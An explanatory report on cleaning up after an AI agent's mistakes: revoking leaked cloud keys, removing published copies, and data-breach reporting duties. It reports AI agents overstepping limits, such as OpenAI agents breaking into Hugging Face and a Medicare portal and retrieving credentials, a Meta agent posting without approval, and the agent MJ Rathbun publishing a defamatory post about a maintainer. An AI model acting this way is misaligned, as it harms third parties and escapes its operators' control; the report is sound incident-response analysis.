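In May 2026 the independent security blog CyberDesserts set up a server that looked like part of an AI application and left decoy AWS keys in files where developers often keep real ones. The keys raised an alert whenever someone used them. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) gives the time between a visitor reading a file and someone using the key from it.

In six cases the gap was about 30 to 105 seconds, and in a seventh it was 37 minutes. The computer that tried the key was often not the one that had read the file, which suggests that automated systems were passing keys along. In one case the same computer then spent six minutes testing whether the key gave access to stored files, email and notifications. Attempts to use one key continued for at least 17 hours after the blog shut the server down.

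The experiment measured time from when a visitor read the file, not from when the blog put it online. The first case came on the second day, so the time from exposure to use was much longer than 90 seconds. The sample was also small, with seven cases on one server, and none involved a key on GitHub. Still, the result is a good reason to revoke a key without waiting for evidence of misuse. CloudTrail typically delivers its records 5 to 15 minutes after a request, so a stranger may have finished exploring the account before the first record arrives.

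A stranger may also be able to use a limited key to gain wider access. Rudgers (2026), in *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover*, gives a second-hand account of attackers who found AWS keys in a public storage folder and took full control of the account in under ten minutes.

### What revocation leaves

Suppose the operator deactivates the key at 10:16, 13 minutes after the push. The logs arrive a little later and contain four requests from an unknown address.

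| Time | What the stranger did with the key | What remains after 10:16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Asked which account the key belongs to | Nothing that matters |
| 10:06 | Downloaded a folder of customer invoices | The stranger's copy of the invoices |
| 10:08 | Requested a temporary session of 36 hours | A session that works until 22:08 the next day |
| 10:09 | Created an IAM user called `support-2` with its own key | A key that works until somebody revokes it |

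The company can't get back any invoices that were taken. It can delete the user `support-2` if it notices it, but the reasonable-sounding name makes that less likely. Kruse recommends checking the storage service's logs as well as CloudTrail. If the company never turned on the storage logs, it may not be able to tell whether anyone took the invoices.

A temporary session is a separate set of credentials that AWS issues to someone who already has a key. Kruse gives lifetimes from 15 minutes to 36 hours, depending on how the holder obtained the session, and warns that rotating the key does not end it. The company can end it early in three ways:

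- It can delete the IAM user, which also stops every program that runs as that user.
- It can add a rule that refuses any session AWS issued to that user before a chosen time, such as 10:16. Programs with older sessions then have to request new ones.
- It can block the user completely for 36 hours, until every old session has expired.

AWS's *Secure access keys* recommends temporary credentials over long-term keys because a long-term key stays valid until somebody revokes it. Temporary credentials are therefore safer when nobody notices a leak. But a company that revokes a leaked key may wrongly assume that this also ends the sessions started with it.

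Some services use self-contained tokens, which hold the user's identity, permissions and expiry time and raise a similar problem. A server accepts such a token without consulting a central list, like the approval servers that check only a signature. If the token lasts an hour and the service issued it at 10:10, it may work until 11:10 even if an administrator deletes the account at 10:16. To stop it sooner, the service needs a list of revoked tokens that every server checks, or it can change the key that signs all tokens, which logs everybody out. Shorter lifetimes reduce the exposure but require more frequent renewals.

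Revoking a key disables every copy of it, but not another credential with the same value. If the agent's commit also contained a database password that the company used for its test database too, the operator would have to change it on both databases. Revoking a secret also breaks any program that reads a copy of it, unless somebody updates that copy. GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 computers and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

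### What Hugging Face revoked

In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its models' involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tokens and had begun replacing other secrets as a precaution. It recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

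The precautionary replacements make sense because a log can show that someone used a credential but often can't rule out that someone copied it. Hugging Face only recommended that users replace their tokens, which protects only those who do. Replacing every user's token without asking would have been safer for the accounts but would have broken any program that relied on an old token.

According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that it had already done so. A service that issues credentials can act on signs of misuse without knowing who is responsible.

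### How many leaked credentials still work

Many owners leave leaked credentials active for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025 and more than 64 per cent in January 2026. It found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025.

| Year of the leak | Still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
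| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

By the time of the test, owners had dealt with 23 per cent of the 2025 secrets and only 36 per cent of those that had been public for three years longer. The comparison is rough because the groups contain different secrets, but it suggests that an owner who does not act in the first year is unlikely to act later.

Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) covers only AWS keys. On 10 August 2026 the company retested 10,616 keys that had worked when it first found them, and 88 per cent still worked. The keys had become public at various times since August 2022, so some had been exposed only recently, which may partly explain why the share is higher than in GitGuardian's figures.

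Some owners left leaked keys active despite warnings. Of 7,590 IAM user keys that still worked, 929 (12 per cent) carried AWS's quarantine policy, and 112 of those had a version that AWS stopped applying in 2023. Truffle Security also reports that 86 per cent of the live keys it could check had no newer key beside them. This is weaker evidence of neglect, because the live keys exclude those of owners who finished rotating and revoked the leaked key.

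Some valid keys pose little danger. Among the accounts whose spending Truffle Security could read, the median spent three cents in July, and many of these accounts are probably abandoned experiments. But 768 of the live keys gave full control of a company's account. Both firms sell tools for finding leaked credentials, and Truffle Security published its study alongside a new product, so they benefit from alarming numbers. Still, their methods differ enough that their agreement on the main point is fairly convincing.

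GitGuardian says companies leave leaked credentials in place because they fear outages. Teams copy a credential into build systems, several repositories and suppliers' software, and then cannot replace it without breaking something they have forgotten. AWS recommends replacing keys at least every 90 days. This limits how long a stolen key is useful. It also gives a company practice at replacing keys and a current list of the programs that depend on each one, both of which it needs after a leak.

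### Do AI agents leak more secrets?

GitGuardian found that 3.2 per cent of commits naming Claude Code as a co-author in 2025 contained a secret, against 1.5 per cent of all public commits. The rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 in December, about the same as the human rate.

The annual average is higher than the highest monthly figure, which would be impossible if both were calculated the same way, so GitGuardian probably used different methods. The December figure is the better guide to newer agents. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as human ones, which gave each commit more room for a secret. The people who used it may have differed too, for example by starting more new projects. The comparison also misses AI-written commits that do not name the tool.

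GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, because a developer can ignore the tool's warnings or tell it to include a key. That caveat applies less to an agent that commits and pushes without anyone reading the changes, as in the example run. Claude Code's rate of 13 secrets per 1,000 commits was no worse than the human rate, but it co-authored 2.16 million public commits in December 2025, which at that rate is about 28,000 secrets in one month.

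### When a rollback brings back the old key

A rollback can undo a key rotation inside the company while leaving it in place at the provider. Suppose the operator finishes rotating the cloud key on Monday, then on Wednesday restores the sandbox to Monday's 10:00 checkpoint, which contains the old key. AWS still rejects that key because its list of valid keys is outside the recovery boundary. Programs in the sandbox that need the cloud stop working.

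The restored agent has no record of the new key. If the only copy of the new secret was in the sandbox, the company has lost it, because AWS shows a secret only once, and the operator has to create a third key. AWS allows each user two keys, and a deactivated key still counts. If the old key was only deactivated, the operator must delete either it or the lost key before creating another. Reactivating the leaked key is the easiest fix, because the restored programs already have it, but it is also the worst. An agent with permission to manage keys might do this while trying to fix the failure. The operator can prevent it by deleting the leaked key once the replacement works everywhere.

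The risk is greater if the company runs the system that decides which credentials are valid. Restoring that system's database to a time before the rotation makes the leaked password or token work again, much as restoring a database revived a used token in the Vault bug report. It also erases the replacement, which locks out the legitimate user. A snapshot saved after the intrusion may also contain the intruder's own account. Kruse advises companies to consider restoring altered data from a backup that predates the leak, but such a backup also predates the rotation. After restoring one, the company has to revoke the old credentials again before it reconnects the system.

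Programs can avoid most of this by fetching the current key from a secrets manager, a separate service that stores credentials, instead of keeping it in a file. A restored sandbox then gets the new key on its next request. If the company had done this before the example run, the key would not have been in the project folder for the agent to commit.

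## How far can published material be withdrawn?

After the restore, the company's blog post is still public, with the wrong price and a link to the spreadsheet of 480 names and addresses. The company can correct the post in a minute, but by then search engines, archives and readers may have made copies, which the company cannot delete itself.

| Where the post is | Who decides | Grounds for removal | Usual time | What remains |
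|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's blog | The company | None needed | Minutes | Every copy below |
| Google's results | Google | The site's owner asks, or the page has gone or changed | Up to a day | Other search engines |
| A web archive | The archive | The archive's own policy | No fixed limit | Other archives |
| Other people's sites | The site's owner or its host | Copyright, privacy law, the host's rules or goodwill | Days to weeks, or longer in court | Copies that nobody has found |

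If the company corrects the post before anyone copies it, only the first row matters. The blog's server log shows which crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages) have requested the post. The company should also clear any caches of its own, because stored copies of the page can keep showing the old price.

### Search results

Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool* describes how a site's owner can hide a page from Google's results for about six months. Google usually processes the request within a day but may refuse it. The owner must enter the page's exact address and submit a separate request for each address where the page is available.

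Google keeps crawling a hidden page, so the page can reappear after the six months. To keep it out permanently, the owner can delete it, put it behind a password, or add a `noindex` tag, an instruction not to list the page. Google warns owners not to rely on `robots.txt`, a file used to ask crawlers to stay away from parts of a site, because a crawler that stays away cannot detect that the page has changed.

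In the example run, hiding the blog post would also hide the correction. The operator should instead ask Google to clear the snippet, the short description under a search result, because it might still show $89. Google then shows no description until it next indexes the page, although a search for the deleted words may still find the page in the meantime.

The spreadsheet is on another company's site, so the operator can't use Google's removal tool for site owners. Anyone can use Google's tool for outdated results, but it rejects a request if the content is still there, so the operator has to close access to the spreadsheet first.

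A later rollback could reverse this work. If the company restores the blog from a backup made at 10:11, the uncorrected post returns, and Google can index it again.

### Delisting in Europe

European data protection law lets people ask a search engine to remove a link from the results for their name, even if the page itself is lawful. This right, called delisting, comes from *Google Spain*, a 2014 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. Mario Costeja González had complained that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover social security debts. The Spanish regulator let the newspaper keep the notices, which it had published lawfully, but ordered Google to remove the links.

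The court agreed that a search engine must remove such links if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding it, for example because the person has a role in public life. In 2022 it added that a search engine must delist information that the person can show to be manifestly inaccurate, even without a court ruling against the author. The search engine normally has a month to answer a request and can extend this by two months in complicated cases. If it refuses, the person can go to the regulator or a court.

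Delisting leaves the page online, and a search for other words can still find it. EU law requires delisting on a search engine's versions for all member states, but not worldwide. The Court of Justice ruled this in 2019, after France's regulator had fined Google for delisting links only on some versions of its search engine. Google must also prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding the links through its other versions. National authorities may still order worldwide delisting after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

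The company could not use this right to remove the wrong price, because it protects only people. But if another site copied the spreadsheet, anyone on the list who is covered by the law could ask Google to remove that site from the results for their name.

### Web archives

The Internet Archive runs the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. A site's owner can email the Archive to ask it to exclude a page. The Archive reviews each request and does not promise a result or a deadline. Exclusion stops visitors from seeing the copies but does not necessarily delete them, and it has no effect on other archives.

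In 2018 the Internet Archive said it had refused a request from lawyers for the American television host Joy Reid to remove copies of her old blog, partly because she was a journalist. The copies later disappeared anyway, because an instruction to exclude them was added to the live blog's `robots.txt` file and the Archive's software followed it automatically. This method may not work for other owners, since the Archive had announced in 2017 that it was moving away from obeying such files.

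The company has little reason to ask the Archive to exclude the blog post. An archived copy shows what price the company published and when, which could help settle a dispute with a customer. But if the Archive has saved the spreadsheet, the company should ask to have it excluded.

### Search caches and AI assistants

Search engines store copies of the pages they index, and other software can read these copies after the originals are gone. Lasso, an Israeli company that sells security for AI products, discovered this when Microsoft's Copilot assistant returned content from one of Lasso's GitHub repositories. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed and cached the repository, according to TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025).

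Lasso (2025) then searched Bing's cache for other repositories that had once been public. It recovered 20,580 repositories, from 16,290 organisations, that their owners had since deleted or made private. They contained more than 300 secrets, such as access tokens and keys. Lasso does not say what share of all such repositories it recovered, so the study shows that material can stay available after a brief exposure, but not how often this happens.

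Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and within two weeks removed the link that let people open Bing's cached pages, according to Enterprise Security Tech. But when Lasso published its findings in February 2025, Copilot could still reach the repositories. Microsoft called the caching behaviour "acceptable", according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*.

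### Crawls and training data

Common Crawl, another non-profit, publishes copies of billions of web pages for anyone to download, and developers often use them to train language models. Truffle Security found about 12,000 keys and passwords in the data that still worked, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats.

Common Crawl and the large AI companies generally let a site refuse their crawlers through `robots.txt`, but this affects only future visits. The company cannot remove its post from a crawl that others have already downloaded, or from a model already trained on it. Reliably removing one page from a model would mean training the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do on request. OpenAI offers a form for people who want ChatGPT to stop giving out their personal information, but blocking an answer does not remove the information from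 the model.

For the example run, training data is probably a smaller worry than search. Models mostly reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data, so they are unlikely to repeat a post that was public for an hour. An assistant that searches the web while it answers can repeat it from a single cached copy, as happened with Lasso's repository.

### Copyright notices

If another site has copied the post, the company can ask its owner to take the copy down. If the owner refuses, US copyright law offers a way to go to the host, the company that stores the site. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a host that follows this procedure is protected from liability for its users' copying:

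1. The copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the copy. The sender states a good-faith belief that the copy is unauthorised and declares, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the owner.
2. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the user.
3. The user can send a counter-notice, which declares under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The user has to give a name and address and accept that a court can hear the case.
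4. The host restores the copy 10 to 14 business days later, unless the copyright owner has sued.

A copy can be taken down without proof of infringement. When a notice concerns only part of a repository, GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* first gives the user a chance to make changes. If the copyright owner then does not respond within two weeks, GitHub treats the notice as withdrawn.

The procedure covers only the sender's own work. The company wrote the blog post, so it could have a word-for-word copy removed, but not a customer's comment that the product cost $89 that morning, because copyright does not protect facts. The procedure probably does not cover the spreadsheet either, because it is a plain list of customers' names and addresses. In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled on a similar list, finding that a telephone company had no copyright in the ordinary alphabetical listings of its directory.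 The notice therefore works best on the least harmful copies. To remove the personal data, the company has to rely on privacy law or on the host's rules, since many hosts forbid posting private information.

The procedure also doesn't cover false statements unless they copy the complainant's own work. The person they harm can sue the author for defamation, but US law generally protects the host from liability for what its users write.

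### The Claude Code source

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. The code was in a 59.8 MB file in version 2.1.88 of the Claude Code package, according to PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Trend Micro, a security company, traced the mistake to the project's list of files to exclude from the package, which did not cover this type of file. Anthropic withdrew the version, but within hours people had copied the code to thousands of GitHub repositories.

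Ars Technica reported that late that day Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice naming one repository and nearly 100 of its forks. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. It can disable a whole fork network when the network has more than 100 repositories and the sender alleges that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent as the original. GitHub (2025) gave the same reason when it disabled a network of 438 repositories after an earlier Anthropic notice.

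In 2026 the disabled network included legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public repository. The developer Theo Browne lost a fork that contained no leaked code, only a change to a skill (a set of instructions for the agent), according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the notice an abuse of the law and said that it was illegal to send one where nothing infringes copyright. That is probably too strong, because US law makes senders liable if they knowingly misrepresent that something infringes, and TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the wider takedown was an accident. Developers lose access to their repositories whether or not a takedown is accidental.

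Anthropic then withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 forks, which together were about 1 per cent of those GitHub had disabled. The others weren't necessarily free of leaked code, because Anthropic may have missed some copies. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* mentions more than 8,100 takedown requests, but that appears to be the number of repositories, not notices.

GitHub's action did not remove the code from other hosts. Within hours a developer had also published *claw-code*, a rewrite of the program's core in Python. Copyright protects the way code is written, not what it does, so a notice against a rewrite is much harder to justify. A court might still consider how closely the new code follows the old.

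### An attack on a maintainer

A copyright notice would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Python charting library Matplotlib. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. Within two hours the agent had searched his past contributions, published a post accusing him of hypocrisy and "gatekeeping", and linked to it from the rejected change. In *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent listed "Made it a permanent public record" among the steps it had taken.

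The agent later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects, according to Willison (2026). Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and also apologised. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that he said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. He had let the agent run for six more days after the attack. He then shut it down and deleted its virtual machine and server, which he said made its internal structure "unrecoverable", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*.

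The operator deleted the agent and left the attack online. The agent's files might have shown how much it had done on its own. Shambaugh could only estimate this, and put the chance that a human had been posing as an AI at 5 per cent. He asked GitHub to keep the account up as a public record. Removing the post would have destroyed evidence without deleting the copies and quotations elsewhere.

The news site Ars Technica also took down an article about the case that contained invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh, which its reporter had generated with AI. An archived copy survived, and Shambaugh linked to it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He asked the site to restore the text and explain the specific reason for the retraction, because its removal had led some readers to doubt the attack itself. Removing a page without explanation can create a new false impression, which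 is another reason for the company to correct its blog post openly instead of deleting it.

Shambaugh relied mainly on a reply, and spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own account. He reports that this "thankfully worked, for now". He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where somebody had linked directly to the agent's post. This is only his impression, but it fits the fact that people who read only the original never see a correction published at a different address.

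### Does asking for removal draw attention?

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her house. People had downloaded it six times before the lawsuit, twice for her own lawyers. In the following month more than 420,000 people visited the site. Writers now use "the Streisand effect" to describe attempts to suppress information that draw attention to it. The case Costeja González brought to make an old debt harder to find also drew wide attention to it.

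Copyright notices carry an extra risk because GitHub publishes the ones it receives, including the addresses of the disputed copies. In the Claude Code case, the first wave of copying happened before the notice, but the mistaken takedown gave newspapers another story about the leak.

These examples probably make the risk look larger than it is, because removals that nobody notices do not become examples and most requests concern pages that few people care about. The risk is highest when the material is newsworthy and the request is public, as with a lawsuit. Messages to site owners, requests to clear search snippets and emails to archives are usually private.

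In the example run, it isn't worth chasing copies of the $89 price. The correction already tells customers the right price, and a demand to delete a copy could attract more readers than the copy itself. But a correction cannot repair the exposure of somebody's address, so the company should privately ask each host to remove copies of the spreadsheet, giving the file's URL and no more detail about its contents than the host needs.

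## When must an exposure of personal data be reported, and does undoing it change the duty?

Anyone with the link could read the names and addresses of 480 people until the operator closed access to the spreadsheet, even if that took only minutes. Many countries require a company to report such an exposure to a regulator, the people affected, or both. The duty depends mainly on who could have seen the data and what harm might follow, so restoring a checkpoint does not end it.

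### Lost data and seen data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, explains that a security breach counts as a personal data breach if it leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. Accidents count, even when no attacker is involved.

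The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) distinguish three types of breach:

- In an *availability* breach, somebody destroys personal data or loses access to it.
- In an *integrity* breach, somebody alters it without authority.
- In a *confidentiality* breach, somebody sees it who should not.

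Restoring a checkpoint can repair lost or altered data. If an agent deletes the customer database and the operator restores it ten minutes later, the company has its data back, and probably nobody has been harmed. But if the agent emails the database to a stranger, the stranger still has a copy after the restore.

A rollback can also cause a breach, for example by erasing a customer's new address or by reopening a file that the operator had closed.

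### When the 72 hours begin

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, such as the company's mail service, handles data on the controller's behalf. According to GDPR.eu's *Art. 33 GDPR*, the controller must notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A notice sent after 72 hours must explain the delay. The processor must tell the controller without undue delay but does not have to notify the regulator.

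The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. It allows a short investigation to find out whether this has happened. In the example run, the operator sees the wrong price at 10:12, but that is not evidence that personal data was exposed. If the operator opens the link at 10:18 on a Tuesday in a browser that is not signed in and sees the list, the company has until 10:18 on Friday to report the exposure, even if the operator closes access a minute later.

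A company cannot postpone the deadline by avoiding the question, because the GDPR also requires it to have measures for detecting breaches promptly. The operator had the email with the link at 10:12, so a regulator could say that it should have checked sooner, though a delay of six minutes would hardly matter compared with one of six days.

The company does not need to finish its investigation by Friday. Greece's regulator accepts a notice before all the details are known, as HDPA's *Notification of data breaches* explains, and the company can send the rest in stages. The notice should also describe what the company has done about the breach, so closing the spreadsheet does not replace the notice and should be reported in it.

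### Who has to be told

How far the duty goes depends on the risk to the people in the data:

| Risk to people | What the controller must do |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | Record the breach internally |
| Likely | Record it and notify the regulator |
| High | Record it, notify the regulator and tell the people affected |

The law firm Wyrick notes that the duty to document a breach applies whatever the outcome. The record lets a regulator check later whether the company was right not to report.

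Under Article 34, the controller need not notify the people affected if it has since taken measures which ensure that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. It is also excused if the data was unreadable to outsiders, for example because of encryption. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead.

Article 33 has no exception for later repairs, but a quick repair can affect the duty to notify the regulator because it may make harm less likely. The EDPB gives the example of data sent by mistake to a supplier the company knows well. If the company can trust the supplier to follow an instruction to return or destroy the data, the breach may no longer pose a risk. The company must still record the breach.

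The EDPB's separate collection of worked examples includes two misdirected emails. In one, the organiser of a language course meant to send a hotel the list of 15 participants but sent it to former participants instead. The list included names, email addresses and food preferences, and showed that two people were lactose intolerant. In the other, a public employment office emailed people about training and accidentally attached a file containing the postal addresses and social security numbers of more than 60,000 jobseekers. Both senders asked the recipients to delete the data. The EDPB concludes that the course organiser only had to record the breach, but the employment office had to notify the regulator and the jobseekers.

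A request to delete therefore counts for little on its own, since the sender cannot check whether the recipients comply. The two cases differ in how many people were affected and what a dishonest recipient could do with the data. The exposure of the 480 names and addresses falls between them.

### The EU's plan to relax the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. It would require companies to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72 to do so, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. The Council, which represents the member states, kept both changes in the position it adopted on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The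 Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The 72-hour limit and the lower threshold therefore still apply in December 2026.

The higher threshold would spare regulators many reports of minor mistakes. It would also make repairs more useful to companies, because a repair that removes the high risk could end the duty to notify the regulator as well as the people affected. The drawback is that the company judges its own repair. Under the current rule, the regulator hears about exposures that pose some risk but not a high one, and can disagree with the company's judgment.

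### Laws that give credit for a repair

Australia's Privacy Act goes further than the GDPR in letting remedial action remove the duty to report a breach. Organisations it covers must notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. But if the organisation acts before any serious harm occurs, and a reasonable person would conclude that serious harm is now unlikely, the law treats the event as if it had never been a notifiable breach. For example, if a company sends a file to the wrong firm, phones at once, learns that nobody has opened it, and confirms its deletion, it does not have to notify anyone.

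This encourages companies to repair a breach quickly, which helps the people whose data was exposed more than a letter notifying them would. It also gives a company a reason to judge its own repair optimistically. An organisation that only suspects a notifiable breach has to assess it within 30 days.

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) starts from the opposite assumption. It covers health providers, insurers and their contractors. If one of them discloses patient data without permission, the law presumes a breach unless the organisation can demonstrate a low probability that the disclosure compromised the data. The organisation has to consider at least four factors:

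- what the data contains and how easily someone could identify the patients
- who received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

Undoing an exposure is one of several factors that determine whether it must be reported. If a clinic recovers a lost laptop and a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files, the clinic probably has nothing to report. If it cannot tell whether anyone opened them, it has to notify the patients within 60 days of discovering the breach.

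Most other American rules come from the states. New York requires notice within 30 days, but only for "private information", such as a name together with a social security number. Names and postal addresses alone do not qualify. A company does not have to give notice of an inadvertent disclosure by someone with authority to access the data if misuse or financial harm is unlikely. It must put this judgement in writing, keep it for five years, and send it to the attorney general if more than 500 residents are affected. The exception refers to "persons", and it is unclear whether an agent's disclosure would count as a disclosure by the employee who ran it.

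### When an agent caused the exposure

Using an agent does not change who is responsible. The company in the example run decided to email its customers and chose the software to do it, so it is the controller. The agent's provider is usually a processor if it handles the data only on the company's instructions. If the provider also uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they deploy.

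It is harder to decide when a company becomes aware of something only its agent has recorded. Suppose the agent logs at 10:09 that anyone with the link can open the spreadsheet, and nobody reads the entry until the following week. Although an agent is not an employee and a log entry is not knowledge in the ordinary sense, a regulator could reasonably object that the company should have read it. The company chose to let software act without supervision, and it is expected under the GDPR to detect breaches promptly. It is safer to send such warnings to a person immediately and count the 72 hours from when they arrive.

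The restore at 10:12 deletes that note from the conversation, along with the agent's other records of the exposure. The company needs some of this evidence to write a notice, and to defend a decision not to send one. The operator should therefore save the following outside the recovery boundary, if possible before the rollback:

- the spreadsheet exactly as it was when the link went out, because the restored data may list different people
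- the history of its sharing settings, to establish when it was open
- the access log, including visitors who were not signed in
- the mail service's delivery records
- the agent's discarded conversation and tool calls
- a note of when a person first learned of the exposure, and how

This conflicts with the advice to delete copies of the old sandbox so that nobody pushes the leaked commit again. The company can keep one stopped copy that only its investigators can open.

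An agent can also cause an exposure without accessing the data itself. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and when the colleague followed it, for about two hours employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

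Rolling back the agent would not have closed the access, because a person had made the change. Unauthorised access by a company's own staff can also be a breach under the GDPR, but the employer can usually identify those employees, check what they opened and enforce their duty of confidentiality. The employer can therefore show that the risk is low more easily than it could for a link on a public blog.

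### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without its usual safeguards and had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, did not notice the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

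| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check of that inbox |
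| 15 September | Its staff confirm the vulnerability |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

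OpenAI attributed the four weeks between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That would be a good reason if the notice had been accurate, but in it OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI later said that the model had retrieved internal files and credentials and written files to the server, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The early assurance may have done harm, since an agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them. Resetting OpenAI's test environment would not have helped, because the credentials belonged to Services Australia and the written files were on its server.

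The rules described above would probably not have required anyone to report the incident. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and breach laws cover personal data, not aggregate statistics. These laws also place the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which was Services Australia. It did not know about the breach, and OpenAI, which did, would have had no duty to report it even if the model had seen patient records. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify and that they would welcome a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

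Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company has since changed its practice and told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and it came when the company was under intense scrutiny.

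A legal duty to report a breach does not guarantee prompt notice, even from government agencies. An audit found that Services Australia reported 117 of its 165 notifiable breaches (71 per cent) to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review into the incident, including that AI companies must report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (actions by an AI system that its users did not intend). It plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The review recommended time limits for reporting, and companies that report promptly should receive some protection from penalties, but how long they will have to report is still unclear, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety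 standards and criminal penalties*.

The EU's AI Act already imposes a comparable duty, whether or not personal data is involved. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or two days for the most severe (Fortune, 2026). In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about agents that hijacked a German wiki. Fortune found no US law that would have required OpenAI to disclose such incidents.

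### The 480 people

In the example run, the agent sends the first emails at 10:08, and the operator closes the spreadsheet at 10:19. For those 11 minutes, anyone with the link could open it. The delayed last batch of emails did not add to the exposure, because its link led to a closed file.

If the spreadsheet service logs all visits, including anonymous ones, and the only visit logged is the operator's at 10:18, the company can show that nobody outside it saw the list. Under the GDPR, it would then record the breach and keep a copy of the log, but it would not have to notify anyone.

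Suppose instead that the log shows 14 other visits and two downloads. Some of the visits may come from security programs that open links in emails automatically, but the company can't identify everyone who visited. It should notify the regulator by Friday. Whether it must also tell the 480 people depends on what the list reveals. A list headed "customers" poses less risk than one headed "overdue accounts". The EDPB considers that disclosing a name and address is unlikely to cause substantial damage in ordinary circumstances, but could have severe consequences if it lets a birth parent find an adoptive family.

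The 480 people know whether they are hiding from somebody and the company does not, which is a good argument for telling all of them, even if the law does not require it. The argument against is the same as for trivial corrections, and is partly why the GDPR sets a higher threshold for telling people than for telling the regulator. With only 480 people, some of whom may need to protect their address, it is probably worth sending a short message saying what was visible, for how long, and whom to contact.

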